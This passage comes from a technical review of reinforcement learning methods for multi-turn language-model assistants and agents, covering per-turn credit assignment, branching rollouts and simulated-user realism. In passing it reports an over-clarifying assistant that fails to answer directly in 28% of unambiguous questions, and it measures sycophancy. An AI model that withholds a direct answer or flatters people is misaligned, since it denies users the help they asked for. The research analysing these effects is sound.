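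| Model | Before training | One score per conversation | Immediate reward per turn | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 31.7 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.6 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 57.2 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 74.2 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Separate rewards for each turn helped every model, and MICA added another 5 to 8 points. GRPO with one score per conversation did about as well as the corresponding version of REINFORCE++. Both parts of the advantage contributed. Qwen2.5-7B scored 50.8 with immediate rewards alone, 54.5 with later rewards alone, and 58.2 with both. Shifting all the weight from immediate to later rewards also lengthened the conversations from about 27 turns to 32. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model no longer ended conversations early for a quick gain.

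The results held up when the researchers trained with other judges. Across three judge models, each trained model's final EMPA scores were within 2.7 points of each other. But MICA needs a judge for every reply, which takes a lot of compute. For the two smaller models, judging the conversations took about 30 minutes per training step on eight high-end processors. Linear conversations require fewer replies than branching ones, but judging them uses some of the compute this saves.

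Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, obtained similar evidence with a simpler formula. Their simulated user reports after each reply how upset it is and how willing it is to engage with the assistant. The method keeps GRPO's advantage for the whole conversation and adds a correction for each turn:

Aₜ = A(conversation) + 15·(rₜ − average r in that conversation),

where rₜ measures the improvement in the user's state at that turn. The corrections add up to zero over a conversation, so they move credit between turns without changing the total. Training raised the benchmark score of Qwen3-8B from −22.4 to +22.4, on a scale where 0 means that the user ended the conversation in the same state as at the start. Without the turn rewards, the score reached only −4.9. With turn rewards but without subtracting their average, it reached +10.0, since good conversations then earned extra credit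 at every turn for a result that GRPO had already counted.

MICA and EIBench show that linear conversations can support detailed credit assignment when the user's state is measured after every reply, though neither includes a tree for comparison. A simulator can provide this measurement because it stores the state as numbers. In medical interviews, the only reliable score may come with the diagnosis, in which case a trainer needs branches or a critic to find out which question helped.

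A tree can also use scores for every turn. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* describes trees that branch for only part of a conversation. The coach and client alternate, and each branches three ways twice, which gives 81 endings. A judge scores every coach reply on three qualities, and each reply's total includes a discounted average of the scores that follow it. Two replies form a pair only if one is at least as good as the other on all three qualities and better on at least one. Three trees per round were enough for training, partly because one tree provides many pairs.

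This work also has no linear version for comparison, but it does compare training with a simulated client that learns and one that doesn't. In the full method, the client is rewarded for messages that the coach handles badly. After 12 rounds, the coach scored 4.25 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.10 for a coach trained on the same kind of trees with an unchanging client. Once the second coach could handle everything its client tended to say, its sibling replies all scored about equally well, so it had little to learn from them. The gap probably overstates the benefit of training the client, because the test client came from the eighth round of the joint training, and only the first coach had practised with clients like it.

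## Branching in software tasks that can be restarted

In the medical and counselling experiments, a language model played the other side of the conversation, but an agent that repairs software interacts with a computer. It reads files, edits code and runs tests, and each step is one command and the computer's response. A trainer can save the computer's state after any step, restore it later and let the agent try a different command. A program can check the result by running the project's tests. Tool-using agents are therefore the best available setting for trees, because sibling branches can start from exactly the same state and their scores don't depend on anyone's opinion.

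Branching from an earlier step requires restoring the software environment as well as the conversation. If the agent deletes a function at step 6 and the trainer restores only the text of step 5, the function is still missing, but the restored history has no record of the deletion. *SPROUT* (2026) criticises earlier branching methods for this mismatch and saves changes to the whole disk at every tool call. According to *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), software projects are well suited to restoration because developers already store every version of the code. Saving running programs as well takes more work. *Planarian* (2026) found that full snapshots took ten times as long as saving only the changes, although most of the delay overlapped with the time the language model took to write its next command.

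The idea is older than language-model agents. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman et al., 2015) described a "vine" method for simulators. The policy first completes several runs, then the trainer returns to selected states along them and tries K actions from each. Using the same random numbers in all K branches makes the differences between actions much less noisy. The method needs many more simulator calls, and it works only if the simulator can return to any chosen state. VinePPO later used the idea in mathematics, where the state is just text.

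### Why siblings give less noisy comparisons

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization* (BPO), adapted the vine to language-model agents. The agent completes one main run. The trainer picks M of its steps, restores the state before each one, and has the agent finish the task from there K − 1 more times. Counting the main run, every fork has K siblings. The estimated advantage of sibling k is its final score minus the average score of the others:

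Âₖ = Gₖ − (average of the other K − 1 scores).

As in REFUEL, this estimate is correct on average, because the current policy chose the other siblings' first steps and finished every run.

To find its variance, suppose that the K scores are independent and each has variance s². The average of K − 1 of them has variance s²/(K − 1), so

Var(Âₖ) = s² + s²/(K − 1) = K/(K − 1) · s².

For separate runs from the opening, s² is the whole variance of the final score. The law of total variance splits it in two:

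Var(G) = E[Var(G|h)] + Var(V(h)).

The variance of a run's score G is the sum of E[Var(G|h)] and Var(V(h)), where V(h) is the expected score from history h. The first term comes from what happens after h, and the second from differences in expected score among the histories that the policy reaches. Siblings share a history, so only the first term can make their scores differ. Their advantage has variance K/(K − 1) · E[Var(G|h)], which is lower than for separate runs by K/(K − 1) · Var(V(h)).

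Suppose the first half of a task leads to one of two equally likely histories, with success rates of 0.9 and 0.1. The overall success rate is 0.5, so the final score has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Within either history, the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 is the variance between the histories. With four runs, K/(K − 1) is 4/3, so the variance of the advantage is 0.33 for separate runs and 0.12 for siblings.

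This result covers only one estimate at one step. Four separate runs give an estimate at every step they take, while four siblings give one only at their fork. Low variance can also mean there is little to compare. In the example, four siblings all end the same way 66% of the time, compared with 12.5% for four separate runs. A tree partly makes up for this by forking in several places. On software tasks, He and colleagues found a usable contrast in 94% of BPO's training steps and 71% of GRPO's.

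### What BPO gained and at what budget

He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B to shop in a simulated online store (WebShop), do household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and fix real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified). The table gives average success rates over three training runs.

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.1% | 60.5% | 24.0% |
| VinePPO | 63.5% | 61.2% | 25.1% |
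| BPO | 67.8% | 66.4% | 29.8% |

BPO leads GRPO by nearly six points, and the standard deviations between training runs are at most 2.3 points, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's summary reports gains of 3.6 to 6.1 points, which doesn't match its table.

It is less clear whether the two methods had equal budgets. GRPO used eight runs per task. BPO's preferred setting, four forks with four siblings each, produces 13 runs (the main run plus three new ones at each fork). He and colleagues write that they either used a subset of these or switched to two forks, which gives seven runs, but they don't say which produced the main results. BPO's main WebShop score, 67.8%, also appears in a test with 13 runs, so that comparison may well have been 13 against eight. The difference hardly matters on WebShop, because 13 separate runs reached only 62.4%, but the other two tasks have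 no such check. The comparison looks fairer when measured by generated text instead of runs. If the forks are evenly spaced along the main run, each side run generates about half as much text as a complete run, so all 13 together generate about as much as seven complete runs.

Saving the state added little time, at 1.9 seconds per fork on SWE-bench, where an average run lasted three minutes. BPO reached GRPO's final success rate on that benchmark in 47.6 hours of training, while GRPO took 74.1 hours.

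He and colleagues also varied the number of siblings on WebShop while keeping the total near 13 runs. Success was 64.8% with two siblings per fork, 67.8% with four, 67.9% with eight and 66.5% with sixteen. Their theory had favoured as many forks as possible, with two siblings each. But it treats all forks as equally informative, and twelve forks in one run probably include many steps where the choice of action makes little difference.

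BPO forks at the steps where the policy has the highest entropy, meaning that it spreads its probability most evenly over possible continuations. Forking at the steps with the lowest entropy gave 60.8%, random steps 64.5% and evenly spaced steps 65.2%. Random forking beat 13 separate runs by 2.1 points, and choosing the forks by entropy added another 3.3, giving BPO a total gain of 5.4 points. Using a separate network to find steps where the sibling branches' prospects differed most gave 68.4%.

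The size of the model updates also varied about half as much under BPO as under GRPO, which He and colleagues take as support for the variance formula. Part of the difference may be due to scale, because GRPO divides its advantages by the standard deviation of the scores, which is at most 0.5 for pass-or-fail results, and BPO doesn't.

### Credit for the steps before a fork

Most steps have no siblings, so BPO passes the results of later forks back to them. A step at position t′ receives

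sum over later forks t of 0.95^(t−t′) · Â(fork t).

This sum does not estimate the earlier step's advantage. V(h) is by definition the average of Q(h,a) over the policy's choices, so the advantages at a fork average to zero regardless of the history's value. In the example, the step that leads to the history with a success rate of 0.9 and the step that leads to the one with 0.1 both get zero expected credit. If a trainer adds up the advantages of all K siblings, the total is exactly zero. The proof that BPO's estimates are unbiased covers the forks but not the steps before them.

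The tree contains the missing information. As in VinePPO, a trainer could credit the steps between one fork and the next using the change in the siblings' average score.

He and colleagues nevertheless report that success fell by 1.8 to 2.4 points when they stopped passing credit back. The formula does not explain this drop. The program may differ from the published description, or the added noise may have helped indirectly, for instance by keeping the agent's behaviour varied.

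In *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite effect with a different kind of credit. They gave shared steps the average result of the branches that followed, which does provide some evidence of how good those steps were. Success in ALFWorld fell from 93.8% to 88.3%, or by seven of 128 tasks. When they shuffled the same credits among the steps at random, success was 87.5%. The extra credit seems to have lowered success whether or not it was informative, perhaps because the shared steps already received credit for the result of their own run.

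### Comparisons within and between trees

In *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) present Tree-GRPO, which starts with M separate runs so that early steps can also be compared. Each run is the trunk of its own tree. The method then picks N random steps in every tree and completes the task again from each, producing a side run. If a side run takes half the work of a complete run, two trees with two side runs each give six runs for the work of four complete ones.

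With R for the final score, each run gets the advantage

A = (R − mean of its tree) / (standard deviation of its tree) + (R − mean of all trees) / (standard deviation of all trees).

Every step of a run receives this number, but the runs in a tree share their early steps. The first terms sum to zero within a tree, so they roughly cancel on the shared steps and mainly affect the steps after a fork. The second terms credit the shared steps according to how well the whole tree did compared with the other trees.

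Ji and colleagues tested the method on agents that answer questions with a search engine. The table shows the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B on questions that usually need several searches. Where they tried several tree shapes, the table gives the accuracy of the best one.

| Budget, in complete runs per question | GRPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.9% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 31.8% | 36.8% |
| 8 | 31.4% | 36.4% |
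| 16 | 33.9% | 37.3% |

Trees with a budget of four runs did better than GRPO with 16 runs. On questions that usually need one search, the trees' lead shrank from 3.2 points at the smallest budget to 0.5 at the largest, as expected when there are few places to branch.

Part of the gain comes from having more runs and part from the comparisons within trees. At a budget of four, the between-tree term alone gave 33.8%, which is 2.0 points above GRPO, and adding the within-tree term gave another 3.0 points. The split was the same at a budget of eight. With the within-tree term alone, training collapsed at a budget of four, where each tree had only three runs, but reached 34.6% at a budget of eight, where each tree had seven.

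The extra runs are also worth less than their number suggests. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIPO*, measured a correlation of about 0.39 between the results of runs with the same first step, in trees for similar questions. N runs in equal trees of m runs then estimate the overall success rate about as precisely as

N / (1 + 0.39·(m − 1))

separate runs. For six runs in two trees this comes to 3.4, fewer than the four separate runs that the same budget buys.

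Later comparisons have been less favourable to Tree-GRPO. In ALFWorld, Zhao and colleagues found that it scored well above GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model (86.7% against 72.8%). With a 7-billion-parameter model, the two methods were level (77.3% against 77.6%), though Tree-GRPO used about 30% more text. They suggest that random forks of a stronger policy mostly repeat what it would have done anyway. On search questions with Qwen2.5-7B, Fu and colleagues list Tree-GRPO at 39.8% and GRPO at 44.5%. In Ji and colleagues' own tests, Tree-GRPO led by only 1.4 points at that size, though it led by 3.5 points with 14 billion parameters.

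A tree can also give each segment between two forks its own score. *Discovery and Reinforcement of Tool-Integrated Reasoning Chains via Rollout Trees* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts with the average score of the endings below a segment. It subtracts the average for the whole tree, separately subtracts the average below the preceding segment, and adds the two differences. Unlike BPO's passed-back differences, this method gives early segments credit for the endings they lead to.

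### Choosing where to branch

High entropy at a step means that the agent could do several things, but not that the choice matters. Suppose it can phrase the same search in ten equally likely ways, each of which leads to success 60% of the time. Entropy is high (2.3 nats), but branching there is useless because every option has the same success rate. At another step, the agent edits the right file with probability 0.8 and the wrong one with probability 0.2, and the success rates are 70% and 10%. Entropy is only 0.5 nats, but branching there is more useful because the choice affects whether the agent succeeds.

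Khomich, Hermansson and Hakimi (2026), in *EPIG-Tree*, derive a rule from the noise in the training update. Let ψ(a) be the change in the model's parameters that most quickly makes step a more likely, μ how often the policy reaches history h, and σ²(a) the variance of the final score after a. One sampled step then contributes noise of

μ² · ( Var over a of [ψ(a)·A(h,a)] + average over a of [|ψ(a)|²·σ²(a)] ).

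The first term is uncertainty about which step to take, and new siblings reduce it. The second is luck after the step, which only repeated endings from the same sibling reduce. Khomich and colleagues write Q in place of A. With Q, the ten phrasings would still appear informative even when their success rates are the same, because ψ(a) differs among them, and subtracting V(h) fixes this.

For repeated endings, the best number after each step is proportional to

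μ′·|ψ(a)|·σ(a) / √c,

where c is the work of producing one ending and μ′ is the weight of that step in training. An ending that takes four times as much work should therefore get half as many repeats.

The rule worked best in simulated control tasks, where Khomich and colleagues could copy any state and calculate a reliable reference update. It gave more accurate updates than both entropy and uniform allocation in nine of 13 environments. The other four had very few possible actions or rewards too sparse for a few trial rollouts to reveal differences. In the word-guessing game Wordle, a small language model won 85.0% of games after training with the rule, 82.5% with entropy-based forks, 80.5% with uniform forks and 79.0% with GRPO. GRPO led at first but then stopped improving. The ranking of the three trees is uncertain because each method had only two training runs.

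In mathematics, the position of the forks made no measurable difference. Fixing a programming error that had applied the advantages to the wrong part of the text mattered far more, raising accuracy to 78.1% both with the new rule (from 54.7%) and with uniform forks (from 62.5%).

Li and colleagues tested their method of branching from promising histories on software repair. Each tree starts with four runs. Every 13 steps, a process reward model scores the unfinished runs. The two best runs each split in two, and any run that scores far below the median stops. After training on these trees, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 27.2% of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.8% after training on trees that split at random and 22.2% after GRPO on groups of eight. Each rate has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so the advantage over random splitting could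 be chance. Other settings of the same method scored between 22.0% and 26.6%, so the gain over GRPO also looks sensitive to tuning.

The scorer decides only where to branch. Training still uses the test results, so the agent is not directly rewarded for scoring well with it. But promising histories get more endings, so they count more in the group average. Li and colleagues accept this bias to get more informative runs. ATPO instead reduces the weight of shared turns to correct for uneven branching.

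### Bias from scoring a selected branch

Fu and colleagues found another bias in methods that decide where to fork by looking at what the agent has just written. The method they build on, AT²PO, finds steps that the policy gave a low probability, returns to the history before each one and samples a new sibling. Only the original step was selected for being unlikely. Early in training, the original steps had advantages that were on average 0.076 lower than those of their new siblings (95% interval 0.056 to 0.096). Two new siblings from the same history differed by only 0.001.

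Suppose an agent makes a common search 80% of the time and succeeds in 60% of those runs, and makes an unusual search 20% of the time and succeeds in 40%. The history before the search then has a value of 0.56. If the trainer returns to that history only after an unusual search, the original run succeeds 40% of the time and the new one 56%. Their average is 0.48, so the steps that led to this history get too little credit. The comparison between the two searches is still correct, because the unusual one is 0.16 worse than average.

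Selective-Inference Policy Optimization (SIPO) uses the previous batch to estimate how much final scores fall as steps become more unusual. It then raises each selected branch's score by the expected shortfall, which depends on the branch's rank among the candidates. For example, the most unusual of 20 candidates should lie about 1.87 standard deviations above the average unusualness. This correction fixes the average that earlier steps receive, but SIPO also uses the corrected score as the branch's own advantage. In the example, a full correction would make the unusual search look as good as the average one and hide that it is a poor choice.

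SIPO also draws two new siblings from half as many histories and rescales the measure of unusualness. With Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 46.6% on questions that need several searches, against 45.8% for AT²PO, and it led by 1.3 to 1.5 points with two Qwen3 models. In a breakdown of the method, the score correction added 0.4 points by itself and 1.8 on top of the other two changes. However, the base version in that breakdown scored 43.0%, almost three points below AT²PO's figure in the main comparison. Fu and colleagues ran each setting once and reported the score of the checkpoint that did best on the test questions. Their evidence for the bias is stronger than their evidence that correcting it helps. With the same number of endings, SIPO's training runs also contained 20% more text, though training took only 5% longer.

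BPO is less exposed to this bias because entropy depends on the history and not on the step the agent took. It can still be biased, though, because it chooses the steps with the highest entropy only after the main run is complete, so whether it forks at a given step depends partly on what followed the original choice.

### Branching from rare successes

If every run fails, neither sibling branches nor separate runs provide a contrast between success and failure. Zhao and colleagues' method, TriGRPO, makes more use of the few runs that succeed. When one run on a task succeeds, the trainer stores its states and actions. If another run on the same task reaches one of those states and is about to act differently, the trainer starts a side branch with the successful run's action and lets the agent continue on its own from there.

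Bayes' rule shows why this should help. Among successful runs, action a appears after history h with probability π(a|h)·Q(h,a)/V(h). Choosing actions with these probabilities instead of the policy's own raises the chance of success by

Var over a of [Q(h,a)] / V(h),

which is never negative. Suppose the only useful action has a probability of 10% and then leads to success 20% of the time. The policy succeeds in 2% of runs. Every successful run contains the useful action, so copying it raises the success rate to 20%.

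The agent learns the copied action by imitation, and TriGRPO credits the steps after it with the difference between the branch's result and that of the run it branched from. TriGRPO also compares each ordinary run with a running average of past scores on the same task and on tasks of the same type, which still gives a signal when all current runs fail. In ALFWorld, TriGRPO reached 93.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.6% for GRPO and 91.0% for the best alternative. On 40 tasks that the 3-billion-parameter model had failed in all 64 initial attempts, TriGRPO reached 70.6%, compared with 38.1% for GRPO.

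The running averages contributed more to these gains than the branches did. At 3 billion parameters, success fell from 93.8% to 89.8% without credit from the branch comparisons, and to 81.9% without the running averages.

### What depends on exact restoration

A trainer can't return a human user to an earlier point in the conversation, so each sibling reply has to go to a different person. If the difference between success rates of 0.9 and 0.1 in the earlier example comes from something the transcript leaves out, such as whether the user can read error messages, the variance of each sibling's advantage rises from 0.12 back to 0.33. The estimate stays correct on average only if the new users resemble those who would reach that point in the conversation.

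Restoring only the text of a software task leaves files from earlier attempts in place, and these can bias every later attempt in the same direction. Agents that only search a fixed collection don't have this problem, because searching changes nothing. Tree-GRPO's main results come from such agents, so they don't test whether saving the state of files and running programs is worthwhile. BPO's SWE-bench results do depend on saving that state. Snapshots can't undo some steps a software agent may take, such as sending an email.

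TriGRPO needs both restoration and exact matches between runs. In ALFWorld, two runs match if the game, the current observation and the available commands are identical. Two conversations with people would rarely match after the opening message, so TriGRPO could rarely copy a successful reply from one to another. Its running averages, however, need neither matches nor restoration. A company could compute them from ordinary conversations if it had a score for each one and could tell which conversations involved the same kind of task.

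## CollabLLM and the gap between simulated and real users

Most of the dialogue experiments so far trained and tested assistants on simulated users. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) also tested its assistant with 201 people.

### Scoring a reply by several short futures

Each training task has a goal that the assistant can't see, such as an article that the user wants to end up with. To score a candidate reply a to a history h, the assistant and a simulated user continue the conversation for at most w more exchanges. They do this three times, and the reply gets the average score:

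MR(h,a) = average over the futures of [task score + judge's score − min(λ · tokens, 1)].

The task score compares the resulting document, program or answer with a reference solution. The judge, a language model, rates how engaging the assistant was on a scale from 0 to 1. The last term penalises text that the user has to read or write. In coding and mathematics λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens lower the reward by half a point, and text beyond 2,000 tokens adds no further penalty. This "multiturn-aware reward" estimates Q(h,a) by looking only w exchanges ahead, as the look-ahead scores in counselling do.

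In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply is a program with extra steps the user didn't request. The other is a question about how to split the text. A judge of helpfulness prefers the program. Both replies get a task score of zero, because the program is wrong and the question contains no program. When the scores include the next two or three exchanges, the question scores much higher, because the user's answer leads to a correct program.

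Wu and colleagues used the scores for both offline and online training. For offline training, GPT-4o wrote several candidates at each turn, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became a DPO pair. The conversation continued from the best candidate, so these are single-path data with look-ahead. Each of three tasks supplied 500 conversations. For online training, Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, wrote both the candidates and the assistant replies in the simulated futures. The scores then served as PPO rewards or were used to choose new DPO pairs. With two candidates, three futures each and w = 2, one turn needs up to 14 assistant replies.

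Three simulated futures give only a rough estimate of a reply's value. In the offline data, the chosen replies scored higher than the rejected ones by an average of 0.07 in document writing, 0.29 in coding and 0.32 in mathematics. Picking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores produces a gap even between equally good replies, so the gap in some of these pairs is probably due to chance.

### Results with simulated users

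GPT-4o-mini played the user in both training and testing. It had access to the goal and instructions to be vague at first, save effort and make occasional mistakes. The table compares the trained models with the original Llama and with the same Llama prompted to ask questions. Document scores measure overlap with the goal article (BLEU). Another model rated interactivity, and the table gives the average over the three tasks.

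| Model | Documents | Programs that pass | Mathematics | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 37 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 47 |
| Imitation of the chosen replies | 35.2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 56 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 12.3% | 15.5% | 60 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 57 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 68 |

The headline 18.5% improvement in task performance is relative. In absolute terms, Online DPO beat the prompted model by 1.8 points on documents, 2.0 on coding and 4.0 on mathematics. If the tests used all 600 coding and 200 mathematical problems that the team sampled, the coding and mathematics gaps are each about one standard error, though it is somewhat reassuring that all three gaps are in the same direction. The gain in interactivity is much larger, but training rewarded a similar rating, and the test's rubric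 gives top marks to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions".

An experiment on documents comes closest to isolating the effect of look-ahead. When the window w is 0, the reward keeps all its parts but covers only the immediate reply. Windows of one to three exchanges gave better documents, shorter conversations and higher interactivity than w = 0, and longer windows generally did better. The result supports look-ahead for this simulated user.

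The trained model also asked for clarification more often on a set of questions about short stories. It did so in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% for the original Llama, but it failed to answer directly in 28% of unambiguous cases, up from 10%.

### The study with 201 people

Participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, each wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with one of three assistants: the original Llama, the prompted version or CollabLLM. They exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the interaction every three turns, then rated the document and the whole experience from 1 to 10.

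Users rated CollabLLM's documents 8.50 on average, and 56.9% gave a rating of 9 or more, compared with 39.3% of the original model's users. The reported 17.6% rise in satisfaction matches the difference between these shares, so it seems to be in percentage points, not a rise in the average rating. The published percentages fit groups of 58 and 61 people, which would make the difference just under two standard errors. CollabLLM's users also finished 10.4% sooner than the original model's users and 15.6% sooner than the prompted model's. Between the sixth and ninth turns, ratings fell for the original model and rose for the other two. Some users complained that CollabLLM asked for information they had already given.

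The study shows that people preferred CollabLLM, but it doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead. Neither comparison model had any of the new training, whereas CollabLLM had also learned from conversations written by GPT-4o and from rewards for brevity and engagement. A fair test would add an assistant trained on the same data and rewards with look-ahead turned off (w = 0). Wu and colleagues also argue that earlier multi-turn methods, including REFUEL, learn only from observed conversations and don't model what a different reply would cause. This is wrong about REFUEL, which returns to an earlier point in a conversation and continues it from a second reply.

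### A critic that knows the answer

SWEET-RL, introduced in the classroom section, scores individual turns without simulating the turns that follow. Zhou and colleagues tested it on ColBench, their benchmark of more than 10,000 tasks in which an assistant has to find out what a simulated partner wants. In the coding tasks, the partner sees a reference program and answers questions about it, and ten hidden tests check the assistant's final program. In the design tasks, the partner describes how the assistant's web page differs from a reference page.

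The critic for coding is itself a language model. Write c for the reference solution, which the critic can read and the assistant can't. The advantage of a reply of L tokens is

A(h,a,c) = (1/L) · sum over tokens of log[ π_critic(token | h,c) / π₀(token | h,c) ],

where each token's probability also depends on the tokens before it in the reply. Training takes two recorded conversations about the same task, adds up the advantages in each, and uses the Bradley-Terry loss to make the better conversation's total higher. The critic then ranks 16 candidate replies at each recorded history. A random reply from the top half and one from the bottom half form a DPO pair. None of these siblings continues, so the histories stay on one path.

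| Training of Llama-3.1-8B | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 22.4% |
| Imitation of successful conversations | 28.2% |
| DPO on whole conversations | 34.4% |
| SWEET-RL | 40.4% |
| SWEET-RL, critic can't see the solution | 31.2% |

SWEET-RL matched GPT-4o on coding. In web design, its win rate against GPT-4o was 48.2%, compared with 42.8% for whole-conversation DPO. But when the critic didn't have access to the solution, SWEET-RL did worse on coding than whole-conversation DPO, so most of its advantage on coding evidently depends on that access. The method also needs enough data to train the critic, and with 3,000 conversations it did worse than whole-conversation DPO.

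Both projects therefore depend on hidden information and on a cooperative partner. A question is worth more if the user always answers it.

### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 airline and shop tasks, with the same agent serving them. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's, and 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of theirs. Simulators tended to give full details early, and they changed approach in situations where people might have complained. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

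Other studies also find simulated users more polite and cooperative than real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found polite expressions in 39.2% of simulated users' turns, compared with 19.9% of real users' turns, and questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. *SimulatorArena* (2025), with 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing, describes simulated users as too wordy and polite. In *TRACER* (2026), judges cited excessive cooperativeness as a sign that the customer wasn't human in 81% to 86% of cases for prompted models, but in 27% for a model trained on real dialogues.

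Clarity is harder to assess. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages in the customer-service study, twice the human rate, even when its instructions were clear. But in *ToolTurns* (2026), people and simulators scored almost equally on clarity and awareness of context. A language model gave those scores, and a clear message can still reveal far more or less than a real customer would.

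Patience has the most direct effect on look-ahead. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that prompted simulators rarely end a conversation. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) measured customers' loss of interest, using conversations between a sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. Chen gave a simulator the real conversation up to some point and compared its next message with the customer's. Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of simulated ones did. The customer seemed to be weighing up the offer in 21.9% of real messages and 40.1% of simulated ones. On a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy), simulated messages scored 0.40 higher than real ones for eventual non-buyers and 0.09 higher for buyers.

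Part of that contrast would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the simulator has no information about which customers will buy. For a given conversation history, it can only reproduce the average mix of reactions, which is too keen for a customer who will leave and too reluctant for one who will buy. Chen's simulator was too keen for both groups, which does indicate a real fault. Adding a prompt that said it could lose interest cut the overall bias to about a fifth of its original size and moved some of the error onto buyers. Chen concludes that better prompting doesn't solve the problem, but a simulator that was right on average would show much the same pattern.

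Small differences between simulated and real users can also change how a conversation develops. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, and GPT-4o played a twin of each person. On a ten-point scale of sycophancy (flattery and unwarranted agreement), the people averaged 1.2 and their twins 3.4. The assistant tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply when a person did, but less sycophantic when a twin did. Overall, the twins ranked the four models in the same order as the people did, but each twin matched its own person's favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

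### Whether the gains survive a different user

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one assistant that differed only in the simulated user they met. One simulator was a model told to role-play a user, as in CollabLLM. Another was the same model fine-tuned on people's messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Language-model judges scored each whole conversation, and GRPO did the training. These are the scores out of 100 when each assistant met different simulated users:

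| User in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-player | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned user | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| User fine-tuned on other WildChat data | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

Training the assistant with the role-playing simulator raised its score by 20 points when tested with the same simulator and by 12 points when tested with either fine-tuned simulator. In a writing study with 283 people, however, this assistant won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57% with the one trained with the role-player. Gains that hold across simulators may therefore not carry over to real users, perhaps because the same judges supplied the scores in training and in the simulated tests.

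A more capable role-player didn't help significantly. Giving it real opening messages and varied personalities did, but the fine-tuned user was still better. Naous and colleagues found that GPT-4o's success on coding and mathematics fell from 74.6% to 57.4% when their user model, also trained on WildChat, replaced a prompted one. But fine-tuning can make a simulated user harder to help without making it more realistic. In the customer-service study, the same user model resembled people less than most prompted models did and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

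The null result for the role-player weakens the case for crediting CollabLLM's success to its simulated futures, but it doesn't directly contradict CollabLLM's study. Suh and colleagues trained a smaller assistant and didn't use conversations written by GPT-4o. Their participants also chose between two replies at every turn and continued from the chosen one, which blurs differences that build up over a conversation.

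### Why errors grow with look-ahead

Suppose that, at every history, the simulator's probability for any set of possible next messages is within ε of the real users' probability. One can then match simulated and real conversations so that each user message is the same with probability at least 1 − ε. After K user messages the two are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)^K. For final scores between 0 and 1, this gives

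|Q_simulated(h,a) − Q_real(h,a)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)^K ≤ Kε.

With ε = 0.1, the error is at most 0.10 after one user message, 0.19 after two and 0.41 after five. The difference between two siblings can be off by twice as much. If every turn has its own score, the bound on the total error grows with K², like the bound for mismatches on the assistant's side.

Learned simulators have the same problem in research on robots and games. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) gives an error bound that grows with the square of the horizon when simulations run from start to finish. It proposes branching from real situations and simulating only k steps. The error from the simulator then grows in proportion to k, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, while the error from changes in the policy shrinks as k increases. Simulating some steps is therefore best if the simulator is accurate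 enough. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise finds that short branches greatly reduce the error.

CollabLLM's window of two exchanges limits the error in the same way, but its futures start from simulated conversations, so earlier user messages may already be unrealistic. Suh and colleagues suggest branching from real transcripts, which would avoid this. Their results fit the theory. The gap between an assistant trained with their fine-tuned simulated user and one trained with a role-player widened as conversations got longer when the fine-tuned user tested them, but stayed flat when the role-player did.

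These bounds describe the worst case, and errors that affect both siblings equally cancel, but simulated users' reluctance to leave affects the siblings unequally. In the example of the crashing script, asking for the error message succeeded 70% of the time and guessing 40%, as long as every user stayed. Suppose 60% of real users leave whenever the first reply doesn't fix the script. Asking then succeeds in 0.4 × 0.70 = 28% of conversations, and guessing in 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.20 = 31%. A simulator whose users never leave would still put asking 30 points ahead, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

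### Learning to influence the user

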